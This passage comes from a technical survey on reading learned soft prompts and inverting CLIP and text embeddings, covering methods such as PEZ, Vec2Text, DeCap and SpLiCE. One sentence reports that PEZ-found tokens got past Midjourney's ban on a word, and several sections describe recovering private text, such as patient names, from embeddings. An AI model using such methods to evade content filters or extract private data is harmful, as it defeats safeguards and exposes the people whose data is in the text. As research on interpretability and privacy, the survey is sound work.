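For other targets, no prompt works. Genewein and colleagues next used a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Even soft prompts fell short, and lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors did not help. Evidence from tosses narrows the network's estimate towards one value, whereas this target requires the estimate to stay split between two. Training the weights did solve the task.

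In the same experiments, Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a Transformer whose weights were still random. With these prompts, its predictions came close to optimal for the two-valued coin, although they got worse quickly on sequences longer than those used to tune the prompt. The network had learned nothing about its tokens, so the prompt can't be a disguised message in words. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, for any function in a broad class of fairly smooth ones, a random Transformer almost surely has a soft prompt that makes it approximate that function. Longer prompts allow better approximations. The proof also shows a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its numbers and the width of the network.

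Soft prompts in trained language models are less flexible than this suggests. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) tried to make models output chosen probabilities for the next token. Soft prompts generally got closer to the target than hard ones. With Llama 3.2 1B, they matched it almost exactly when it concentrated the probability on a few tokens, but did worse when it spread the probability more widely.

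Making a text prompt longer doesn't always let it match a soft prompt either. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) treats a task as a list of questions with required answers. If a model can't solve a long list without a prompt, then with high probability a short hard prompt won't enable it to. A prompt much longer than the list tends to make the model copy the same answer from the prompt for all questions with the same length and last token.

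In some cases, a written prompt with the same effect as the learned vectors certainly exists. For *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers generated documents from a written prompt, then trained a soft prompt to make the model produce similar ones. The more documents they used, the closer the soft prompt's effect came to that of the written prompt. Someone who had only the learned vectors could not tell from their unreadability that such a text existed.

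Genewein and colleagues could check all 64 candidates because they used coin tosses. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible texts of just five tokens. Finding a text that works would therefore prove that a wording exists for a real soft prompt, but failing to find one would be very weak evidence that none exists.

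## Why CLIP's text encoder offers no way back to words

A CLIP embedding is hard to turn back into text for two separate reasons. CLIP has no component trained to map a pooled embedding to words, and the embedding may not hold enough information to rebuild the text it came from. Researchers can work around the missing component by training a decoder or by searching for text whose embedding is a close match. If the embedding lacks the information, though, neither method can reliably recover the original text.

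Findings about the pooled embedding apply most directly to CoOp, because its learned vectors affect CLIP's answer only through that embedding. They apply less directly to pseudo-words in Stable Diffusion, which affect the image through the whole sequence of encoder states.

### What contrastive training needs to keep

CLIP learned from batches of about 32,000 pictures with their captions. If $u_i$ is the vector of picture $i$ and $v_j$ the pooled embedding of caption $j$, one half of the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

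$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss that has two halves. The first half falls when a picture's own caption scores higher than the other captions in the batch, and the second swaps the roles of pictures and captions. The loss doesn't depend on what else one could recover from a caption's vector.

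CLIP is trained to match each image to its caption among the others in a batch. If a photograph shows a horse eating grass and the other captions describe kitchens, football matches and wedding cakes, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to pick out the right one. Word order would help only if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", which almost never happens. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025) use this example in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* and note that models trained this way often give the absurd caption the higher score.

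The argument shows that word order and relations can disappear from the embedding without raising the loss much. One way to test whether they do is to try to recover the sentences from their embeddings.

### Rebuilding captions from frozen vectors

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, added a decoder to CLIP, which has none. They froze the text encoder, passed each pooled embedding through a learned linear map and a normalisation step, and trained the decoder of T5-large to output the original caption. They used only the captions, not the images, from a collection of three million web image descriptions.

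They tested the decoder on 18,100 short descriptions of one or two objects. They paired the objects at random, producing scenes such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so the decoder couldn't fill gaps by guessing what usually happens. Only an exact match counted as correct, because looser measures can give a wrong sentence partial credit. For example, BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scores "a penguin on top of a hill" at 48 out of 100 when the right answer is "a reporter on top of a penguin".

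The table gives the percentage of exact matches for two sizes of CLIP and for Sentence-BERT, a text-only encoder trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings. Each example represents a type of sentence, and most types have several hundred instances.

| Type of sentence | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
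| a cat yawning | 15.4 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| a cat on the right and a dog on the left | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| two cats | 0.3 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8 | 7.8 | 19.4 |
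| Average, without numbers and negations | 13.2 | 28.5 | 41.6 |

The larger CLIP handles one object with one property fairly well, but it does much worse on sentences that involve spatial relations between two objects, counts of objects or negation. Moving from the smaller CLIP to the larger one raised the score by 20.7 points on sentences without spatial relations, but by only 4 points on sentences with them.

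Some of the low scores come from how the decoder was trained. The smaller CLIP scores 3% on "a cat" but 38.2% on "an orange cat", so the score probably doesn't measure only how much information the vector holds. The decoder learned from web captions, which usually contain more than the name of one thing, so it added details. For example, it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", even though the vector clearly contained the tarantula.

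A second measure avoids this problem. Kamath and colleagues used sentences in which each property must go with the right object, and checked the word order whenever the decoder had found all the right words. The order was wrong in 51.8% of these cases for the smaller CLIP and 55.5% for the larger. If only two arrangements make sense, random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Sentence-BERT, which was trained without pictures, did only somewhat better at 44.2%, so matching text to pictures isn't the only kind of training that loses word order.

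### Is the information missing, or only the decoder?

A low score could mean that a single vector can't encode a sentence, or that T5 is bad at decoding vectors. To rule out both, Kamath and colleagues averaged the states of T5's encoder into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and trained the encoder so that a decoder could rebuild the caption from that vector. They then shuffled the order of the numbers in the vectors and gave them to the same kind of decoder they had used for CLIP. This decoder rebuilt 92.9% of the sentences exactly, compared with 13.2% and 28.5% for the two CLIP models.

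Even a capable decoder trained on plenty of text failed to recover most of the sentences, so the missing decoder is not CLIP's only problem. Vector length doesn't explain the whole gap in recovery, since Sentence-BERT and the larger CLIP both use vectors of 768 numbers.

Two different captions almost never get exactly the same vector, so the information is still there in principle, and someone who could test every possible text would eventually find the right one. The experiment shows that the traces of order and relations are too faint, or stored too awkwardly, for a large decoder to use. Kamath and colleagues tried only one type of decoder, and they warn that the language patterns T5 learned in training may affect its output.

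CLIP itself can't make much use of these traces. Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photographs with captions that differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". The larger CLIP failed to match both captions to the right photographs in 96% of the pairs where the decoder failed to rebuild one or both captions, and in 59% of the pairs where the decoder rebuilt both. Some of the failures in the second group may come from the image encoder.

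Results from a model with different training also support the explanation based on the loss. NegCLIP is the smaller CLIP trained further on hard negatives, which are wrong captions that closely resemble the right one, including captions with their words rearranged. With word order now affecting the loss, exact matches rose from 13.2% to 28.6%, and the share of sentences with the right words in the wrong order fell from 51.8% to 37.2%.

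Kwon and colleagues went further and trained CLIP's text encoder for rebuilding. They attached a frozen T5 decoder and adjusted the encoder so that T5 could produce another caption of the same picture from the embedding. Average accuracy on five tests of relations and word order rose from 62.2% to 63.9%. In their full method, which also pulls paraphrases together, raising the weight of the rebuilding term from 0.1 to 2 lowered the average from 64.1% to 61.8%. Some training on rebuilding therefore helps the encoder match text to pictures, but giving it too much weight makes the matching worse.

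Neither retrained encoder would help someone who already has a CoOp prompt, because training fitted the prompt's vectors to the original encoder.

Learned prompts pose a further difficulty, because all the vectors in these experiments came from real sentences. Even with the encoder built for the purpose, the decoder made mistakes on a sentence unlike the training captions, about a penguin in a spacesuit walking a robot dog on Mars next to Santa Claus. It kept the penguin and the spacesuit, turned the robot dog into a "dog robot", and left out Mars and Santa Claus. A learned prompt may be much further from ordinary captions than that sentence was, and there may be no original sentence to recover.

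### Searching for real tokens

CLIP can't write text, but a search can propose texts, encode each one with CLIP, and keep whichever comes closest to a target vector. However, CLIP's vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{37}$ candidates that are just eight tokens long.

PEZ, the algorithm that Wen and colleagues introduced for finding hard prompts, uses gradients to narrow the search. It keeps a continuous prompt $P$, which starts as the embeddings of random tokens, and repeats two operations:

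$$P' = \mathrm{proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

Nearest-word projection turns $P$ into a real text $P'$. PEZ then computes the gradient of the loss at $P'$ but applies the step to $P$. A single step is usually too small to reach another token, but $P$ keeps its position between steps, so small steps in the same direction add up until one of its vectors is nearest to a different token. Older methods moved $P$ to the nearest tokens after every step, so it could get stuck.

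PEZ computes the loss on real tokens throughout, so its reported score is the score of the text it returns. The nearest-word readings of CoOp come from projecting a finished soft prompt onto words, and nobody has checked the loss on those words.

To describe a picture $x$, Wen and colleagues minimised the loss $1-\cos(f(P'), g(x))$, where $f$ is CLIP's text encoder and $g$ its image encoder. After 3,000 steps, they gave the resulting eight tokens to Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to compare the new picture with the original. On photographs of everyday scenes, the similarity was 0.677. CLIP Interrogator, which combines a captioning model with a bank of about 100,000 phrases, reached 0.690 but needed around 77 tokens.

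Eight soft vectors optimised for the same purpose reached only 0.420, even though Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder. Optimisation could move them anywhere in the embedding space, and it found vectors that scored well with CLIP but worked poorly as prompts for the image generator. Restricting prompts to real tokens apparently prevents only some of this. As hard prompts got longer, the score they were optimised for kept improving, but the pictures stopped improving at around 16 tokens.

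The texts are only partly readable. One prompt, "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest", produces a surfer inside a wave. A reader would probably guess that "surfing" matters and the last two strings are noise. Wen and colleagues found that "nbappinterest" and "assaulted" are unnecessary, but "regrann" helps keep a second person out of the picture and the surfboard in one piece. A reader couldn't tell this from the prompt without removing words and looking at the results.

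PEZ can also take a text embedding as its target, which is the version closest to translating a learned prompt. Wen and colleagues used it to shorten prompts written by people, by minimising the loss $1-\cos(f(P_{\text{target}}), f(P'))$. A long request for a digital painting of a cat with an energy drink became "fanart cat drink", and the pictures stayed similar.

The target in this loss doesn't have to come from words, so a CoOp embedding could be used instead. But CoOp produces a different embedding for each class, so a translation of the shared prompt would have to match every class's embedding when followed by that class's name. A translation that matched only one class could just be a good description of that class.

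A matching text would also not be unique. Wen and colleagues got around a ban on the word "Afghan" in the image generator Midjourney by searching for other tokens with an embedding similar to the banned phrase's. If several unrelated-looking texts have embeddings close to the same vector, which one a search returns depends partly on where it started.

### Why the search prefers odd text

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, offer an explanation for the gibberish. Suppose a search looks for the text $T$ that makes an image $I$ most probable. By Bayes' theorem,

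$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(I)\,P(T \mid I)}{P(T)}$$

The image is fixed, so $P(I)$ doesn't change. A text therefore scores higher if it is likely given the image, as a good caption should be, but also if it is unlikely in general, because $P(T)$ is in the denominator. If two texts are equally likely given the image, the one that is less likely in general scores higher.

CLIP's score only approximates $P(I \mid T)$, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to PEZ. But there is a simpler reason to expect the same result. Nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish, so a search with no preference for sentences has far more chances to find a high score among them than among sentences.

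Kim and colleagues add the missing preference by multiplying the two probabilities:

$$\hat T = \arg\max_T\ P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)\; P_{\text{LM}}(T)^{\alpha}$$

The second factor comes from a language model such as Llama 2, and $\alpha$, set to 0.67, controls how much fluency counts. The method needs no gradients. It starts with the token from CLIP's vocabulary that best fits the picture. The language model proposes the ten most probable continuations, CLIP scores them against the picture, and the ten texts with the best combined scores go on to the next round. This repeats until no continuation improves the score or the text reaches its maximum length.

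Kim and colleagues then removed each half in turn, using AI-generated paintings whose original prompts were known. They measured how similar the new pictures were to the originals, and compared the new prompts with the original ones using BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts.

| What guides the choice of words | Picture similarity | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and the language model | 0.735 | 0.801 |
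| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

CLIP alone finds the prompts that work best, and they are the hardest to read. Fluency costs some accuracy.

The last row shows that BERTScore measures faithfulness poorly. Without CLIP, the language model writes a prompt that isn't based on the picture, yet its BERTScore is almost as high as the full method's. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, "four of the shrimps and a rabbit" scores 0.91 out of 1 as a version of "two rabbits and three shrimps".

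Editing the prompts gives better evidence. When Kim and colleagues changed single words in their fluent prompts, for example "winter" to "spring", the pictures changed accordingly. When they edited prompts from PEZ and textual inversion to get four wolves, the number of wolves didn't change. At least in these selected examples, the words in the fluent prompts have the effects a reader would expect.

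All this concerns descriptions of images. If the target were a CoOp embedding instead, the language model would still produce a plausible sentence, whether or not the embedding corresponded to one. Giving fluency more weight would make the result depend more on what people usually write and less on the vector. The sentence would be plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense but might not be faithful.

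### Inverting embeddings of known captions

Testing whether a search recovers the right words requires embeddings whose text is known. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) encoded 100 photo captions with ordinary and robust CLIP encoders, then used PEZ to look for texts with the same embeddings.

A robust encoder's output changes little when its input changes slightly. To train one, Abad Rocamora and colleagues looked for the single-character change that moved a caption's embedding furthest, then adjusted the encoder to bring the altered caption's embedding back to the original encoder's embedding of the correct caption. They expected better inversions because robust training makes gradients easier to interpret in image models.

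Each cell in the table gives the number for the ordinary encoder first, then the robust one. "Words recovered" is the percentage of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the result. BLEU also depends on word order.

| Encoder | Cosine with the target | Words recovered (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.89 → 0.95 | 34.4 → 46.4 | 8.3 → 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 33.5 → 49.0 | 8.9 → 13.7 |
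| ViT-g/14 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 43.7 → 54.8 | 5.6 → 12.2 |

The robust encoders do better on every measure, but even the best one recovers only a little over half of the words, and BLEU scores stay low. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the poor word order may come from CLIP's tendency to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

For the caption "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open.", for example, the search produced "view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows" from the ordinary ViT-g/14 embedding. This is fluent and contains most of the important words, but it swaps "clean" and "white", and a reader who didn't know the caption would have no reason to doubt it.

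These errors come partly from the search, which stopped before finding the original caption, whose cosine would have been exactly 1. But the ordinary ViT-g/14 reached 0.94 while recovering fewer than half the words, so a text can score very close to the target and still be mostly wrong. With a learned prompt, the cosine would be the only way to judge the recovered text.

A robust encoder might make it possible to read prompts trained with the ordinary one, since its training keeps its embeddings close to the ordinary encoder's. But in this experiment each encoder inverted only its own embeddings, all of which came from real captions.

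### A decoder trained afterwards

A search starts from nothing for every vector. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DeCap*, instead trained a small decoder to invert CLIP's frozen text encoder in general. It is a Transformer with four layers. It receives the pooled embedding in place of a first word and learns to continue with the caption:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{i=1}^{|t|}\log P\big(t_i \mid t_{<i},\ f(t)\big)$$

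Here $t$ is a caption, $t_i$ is its $i$-th word and $f(t)$ is its normalised embedding. Training needs only text, as in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, but the purpose was different. Li and colleagues wanted to caption pictures by giving the decoder an image embedding. They assumed that CLIP places pictures and matching texts close together.

Doing this directly worked badly. On a standard set of photographs, the captions scored 8.1 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of their shared space (the modality gap), and the decoder had been trained only on text embeddings.

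Li and colleagues solved this by moving the image embedding $v$ into the text region before decoding it. They stored the embeddings $m_1, \dots, m_N$ of a million captions and replaced $v$ with a weighted average of them:

$$v_{\text{proj}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(m_i\cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(m_k\cdot v/\tau)}$$

The average gives most weight to captions that fit the picture well. Using it raised CIDEr from 8.1 to 42.1 with the same decoder and pictures. Returning the best-fitting stored caption without a decoder scored 25.6, and decoding that caption's embedding scored 27.1. Averaging over many captions therefore scored 15 points higher than decoding the best one alone.

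The low first score suggests that the decoder may also fail on learned prompts. CLIP's training had made image embeddings score highly with the right captions, but the decoder still couldn't turn them into accurate captions because they were unlike its training data. The embedding of a CoOp prompt might be closer to that data, since it comes from the text encoder. But it is computed from input vectors that no text produces, and Li and colleagues tested the decoder only on pictures and videos.

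One could also apply their remedy to a learned prompt, and the output would probably become fluent. But the average contains only what the stored captions contain. If training had given the prompt's embedding a property that no mixture of captions shares, the averaging would remove that property before the embedding reached the decoder, and the decoded text would describe only the rest.

The text used to train the decoder and fill the memory also affects the description. When Li and colleagues used sentences from novels, CIDEr was 31.9. With the same CLIP model and photographs, but captions collected for the kinds of object in the test, it was 50.6. The output of a decoder added afterwards reflects both the vector and the decoder's training text, and a reader can't easily separate the two.

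A partial check is to encode the decoder's sentence with CLIP and see whether it classifies pictures the same way the learned prompt did. If the results differ, the sentence has left out something that matters. Matching results make the sentence a good substitute for the prompt on those pictures, but it may still be the wrong sentence, as the kitchen example shows.

### Splitting the embedding into named concepts

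The third approach identifies the concepts in an embedding rather than producing a sentence. SpLiCE, a general method for CLIP embeddings, expresses a vector as a sum of word embeddings with positive weights, using as few words as possible. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applies SpLiCE to prompts learned with CoOp and calls the result PromptSpLiCE. SpLiCE is the only method in this section that has been used on learned prompts.

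The procedure resembles the mixtures that Ju and colleagues computed for BERT, but it works on the encoder's output instead of its input. Kamiya and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of web captions and encoded each one with CLIP. CLIP's text embeddings all share a large common component, so they subtracted the average word embedding from every vector and rescaled the results to length 1. If $\tilde C$ is the matrix whose columns are the resulting word vectors and $\tilde z$ is the embedding of a prompt with its class name, treated in the same way, the weights are

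$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\tilde C w - \tilde z\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

Kamiya and colleagues trained CoOp on 11 datasets with 16 pictures per class, starting from "a photo of a", and compared each word's weight before and after training. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words remained in the top ten. Another 6.8 dropped below rank 100, and about as many rose into the top ten from below that rank.

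Most of the new words don't help a reader. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "poles" and "typewriter" rose. The words that stay may also be weak evidence about the learned vectors, since the class name is part of the prompt before and after training.

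"Baseman" also rose for "lined", a class in a dataset of textures. Baseball players, cropland and lined surfaces have nothing obvious in common. The word may stand for a direction in the embedding space that has no name.

Kamiya and colleagues derive a possible reason why training favours unexpected words. CLIP's score depends only on the direction of the embedding. If $z$ is the embedding of a prompt, $f$ that of a picture and $s$ the cosine between them, then a small increase in the weight of word $j$ changes the score in proportion to

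$$f\cdot\tilde c_j - s\,\big(z\cdot\tilde c_j\big)$$

The two terms cancel for a word that already points in nearly the same direction as the prompt, so adding more "farmland" to an embedding that already points towards farmland hardly changes its direction. A word that points elsewhere but has something in common with the pictures can change it more. This derivation gives only an intuition for what happened, because it treats the weights as if training adjusted them directly, whereas CoOp adjusts the input vectors.

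Kamiya and colleagues point out that some of the changes in words could come from instability in the method and not from CoOp. Many words in the dictionary have similar embeddings, so different sets of words can reconstruct a vector about equally well. A slight change in the vector may then lead the method to swap one word for a related one.

A comparison with ordinary text would help to tell them apart. If changing "a photo of a" to "a picture of a" also replaced most of the top ten, it would mean little that only 1.6 of them remain. Accuracy did tend to improve most on the datasets where the weights changed most, with a correlation of 0.64. That suggests the changes aren't all noise, but there are only 11 datasets, and one of them, the satellite images, has both the largest change in the top ten and a gain of 60 points.

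The lists of ten words are also only a small part of the reconstruction. For the learned prompts, it took about 450 weighted words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the original embedding, which is too many to read as a description. Even that reconstruction is inexact. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.98} = 0.2$ apart, so replacing one with the other can change a picture's score by up to 0.2. In CLIP, where $\tau$ is about 0.01, a change of 0.01 in one class's score multiplies its odds against another class by about 2.7. The typical error will be much smaller than the maximum, but the cosine alone doesn't show that the 450 words would classify pictures as the learned prompt does.

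Kamiya and colleagues say the same about the top ten words, whose effect on CLIP's predictions they did not test. One could test it by classifying the pictures with an embedding rebuilt from the ten words, as Ju and colleagues did with their mixtures. Until someone runs that test, we don't know whether the parts of the reconstruction labelled "defend" and "baseman" have anything to do with why the prompt works.

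## What T5's decoder adds, and what it does not

T5 has a decoder, which CLIP lacks. Google trained T5's encoder and decoder together, so T5 doesn't need a separate text generator. How much the decoder helps with reading a soft prompt depends on what input it receives and what it was trained to generate.

### The path of a soft prompt

Suppose a soft prompt has $p$ vectors and the user's text has $n$ tokens. The encoder processes the stacked matrix $[P_e; X_e]$ and outputs $p+n$ states, $h_1, \dots, h_{p+n}$. Each time the decoder produces a token, each of its layers gives every state an attention weight $a_j$ and adds up the results. For one attention head, with a learned matrix $W$, this is

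$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,h_j W \;+\; \sum_{j=p+1}^{p+n} a_j\,h_j W$$

The weights add up to 1. The first sum covers the prompt's positions and the second covers the user's text. The decoder receives only the states that the encoder computes from the learned vectors.

The two sums don't cleanly separate the prompt from the text. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so the states at the prompt's positions change with the user's text. A prompt for classifying film reviews, for example, has different encoder states for every review. Running the prompt with no text would give a single set of states, but ordinary prompt tuning never includes that case, so training doesn't determine what the decoder would write.

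### Answers and descriptions

With T5, a prompt's effect appears as text. Someone who receives an undocumented soft prompt can run it on varied inputs and read the answers. If the decoder keeps writing "positive" and "negative", the person has learned the labels. A CoOp prompt, by contrast, only scores class names that the user supplies.

But the words the decoder produces are answers, and prompt tuning never rewards a description of the task. The reader still has to infer the task from examples, and several tasks may fit the same examples. The film-review prompt that Ju and colleagues trained for BERT also responded to praise of food, which a reader could not tell from the word "positive".

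T5's other advantage is that its decoder is trained to turn internal vectors into words. Passing a learned vector $v$ straight to the output layer, which scores each word by a dot product, would bypass the decoder. In the original T5, which uses the same embedding table for input and output, this is only nearest-word projection by dot product. In version 1.1, which Lester and colleagues used, the output layer has a separate table, so the scores wouldn't compare $v$ with input embeddings.

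T5's decoder learned to write text from encoder states that came from real text. The encoder states produced by a soft prompt are generally outside that distribution. The prompt still works because gradient descent adjusts its vectors until this particular decoder writes the right label. The mismatch becomes a problem when someone wants the decoder to write something the prompt wasn't trained to produce, such as an explanation.

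### A decoder that learned to fill gaps

T5's original training task, span corruption, makes the problem worse. A program replaces each of several short stretches of a text with a numbered marker. In an example from Lester and colleagues, the encoder receives "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" with one marker in place of "for inviting" and another in place of "last". The decoder must output the first marker, "for inviting", the second marker, "last", and a closing marker.

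Version 1.1 of T5 was trained only to fill gaps in text. It never received ordinary text without gaps, and every text it had to produce began with a marker. Full tuning can easily change this behaviour because it updates the decoder. Lester and colleagues suspected that changing it with a soft prompt would be difficult, since the decoder stays frozen.

"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" compares three set-ups. The first uses T5 1.1 as released. The second uses the same model but adds a marker to the start of every target answer, so that the task looks more like T5's pre-training. The third uses a T5 model that was first trained further on ordinary text continuation, where the encoder receives the start of a passage and the decoder writes the rest. This further training, called LM adaptation, happens once, before any prompt tuning.

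With the released model, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks, the three middle sizes never learned to output a permitted label and scored 0%, usually because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Repeating the training three times gave similar scores, so an unlucky random start wasn't the cause. The smallest model did better than all three, and the 11-billion-parameter model did well in every set-up. Adding a marker to the answers helped little.

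LM adaptation made prompt tuning work reliably at every size. Adaptation ran for up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original training, and longer runs generally gave better results. Lester and colleagues conclude that moving the model from gap-filling to ordinary text is not trivial.

Gradient descent had a full set of labelled examples and could choose any vectors, yet it couldn't get some of these decoders to write "yes" or "no". So there is little reason to expect the same decoders to write a sensible description of a prompt without being trained to.

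A more promising request would use the gap-filling format that T5 was trained on. An experimenter could put the soft prompt into a sentence such as "The instruction ... asks the reader to", followed by a gap for the decoder to fill. The encoder would still have to treat the learned vectors as a phrase, which may not work for vectors whose effect depends on later layers.

No published study appears to have tried this or any other way of getting T5 to describe or reconstruct its own soft prompts. The closest work, such as *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, uses decoder-only models. The common suggestion that T5 could "decode" a soft prompt because it has a decoder is therefore untested. The best evidence about what such a decoder could learn comes from a different problem.

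### Vec2Text

Search engines and chatbots often store documents as embeddings, one vector per passage. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone who obtained such a vector could recover the passage. Their method, Vec2Text, uses two copies of T5-base, each with about 235 million parameters including the added layers.

The first copy, the inverter, makes an initial guess. T5's encoder expects a sequence of vectors, so a small network turns the single embedding $e$ into sixteen vectors, each the size of a T5 token embedding:

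$$\mathrm{EmbToSeq}(e) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The encoder processes the sixteen vectors, and the decoder generates text from its output.

The second copy, the corrector, improves the guess. Vec2Text embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced $e$, which gives a vector $\hat e$. The corrector takes sixteen vectors each for $e$, $\hat e$ and the difference $e - \hat e$, along with the word embeddings of the guess, and writes a new text. The cycle then repeats. Morris and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to $e$.

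They tested an open model, GTR-base, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table gives the percentage of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | Inverter alone | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| ada-002, up to 32 tokens | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| ada-002, up to 128 tokens (81 on average) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

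The first column shows that one pass of a decoder can understate how much information an embedding holds. For GTR-base, the inverter recovered none of the texts exactly in one pass, although the vectors held enough information to recover 92% of them. The T5 decoder that Kamath and colleagues trained on CLIP's vectors also had only one pass, so repeated correction might recover more from CLIP than their figures suggest. It probably wouldn't close the whole gap, because their decoder did very well on vectors from an encoder they had trained for the purpose.

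Errors in the recovered text can be hard to spot. On clinical notes with invented patient names, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. In one note, "Arntson" became "Arpson", which is just as plausible a surname.

The sixteen vectors that enter T5 resemble a soft prompt. They have the right size, they generally match no token, and they make the decoder write a particular text. Vec2Text therefore shows that an encoder-decoder model can learn to turn vectors that aren't words into text. But it learned this from millions of passages paired with their embeddings, in training that updated all of T5's weights, and a frozen T5 can't do it.

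It could also check its guesses, because a guess whose embedding has a cosine of exactly 1 with the target is almost certainly the original text. A soft prompt usually has no original text. A correction loop could still compare what the guess and the soft prompt make the model do, but each comparison would take many inputs, and no score would confirm that the search was finished.

### Inversion in 2026

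Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for newer commercial embedding models and kept its T5-base design. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, at most five corrections and no beam search. They recovered these percentages of the texts exactly, ignoring case.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
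| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 |

The GTR-base results are far below the 92% from 2023, but the texts and the search differed, so the gap doesn't show that the method has become less effective. Elaasar and Lopes suggest health questions may be easier to recover because they often repeat phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". If so, part of the success comes from the decoder's knowledge of common phrasing rather than the vector. Short pieces of computer code were the hardest to recover.

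Vec2Text's most important weakness for soft prompts is that it recovers text poorly from vectors that differ from those real text produces. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to each number in the embeddings cut Vec2Text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value, though the embeddings remained almost as useful for search.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why the correction step fails. They consider an embedding service that adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. If $z$ is the clean embedding of the hidden text and $f(\hat x)$ the clean embedding of the guess, the corrector receives the difference

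$$\big(z - f(\hat x)\big) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

The corrector uses the first part to improve the guess, and this part shrinks as the guess gets better. The second part, the difference between two random noise vectors, doesn't shrink. Its length is about 0.39 for an embedding of 768 numbers. When the guess is close to the right answer, the corrector is therefore working mostly from noise.

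One solution is to train a denoiser that moves each vector back towards the embeddings of real text before T5 receives it. On noisy vectors, this raised BLEU to about two and a half times that of Vec2Text.

A denoiser would be less useful for soft prompts, because training doesn't shift a vector at random. Trabucco and colleagues moved a vector from "strawberry" so that it produced a sombrero. A denoiser would tend to remove that shift as if it were noise, and the decoder would then write "strawberry".

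Other recent methods do not use T5. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a model that starts with every token hidden and predicts all positions at once, then refines its predictions over eight passes. The model has only 78 million parameters and does not need to embed its guesses. On 32-token texts, it got 81.3% of the tokens right for one embedding model. Even at that accuracy, only about one text in 750 would be completely correct if errors were independent, though they probably cluster in some texts.

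*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods that need little or no training on the target model. ALGEN trains a text generator for one embedding model and uses a linear map to bring another model's vectors into the first model's space. Zero2Text has a language model propose sentences and uses a linear map to score them, updating the map as it goes. Trabucco and colleagues' findings with linear maps suggest that ALGEN might translate the word next to a learned vector and miss what training had added.

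### Image generators leave the decoder out

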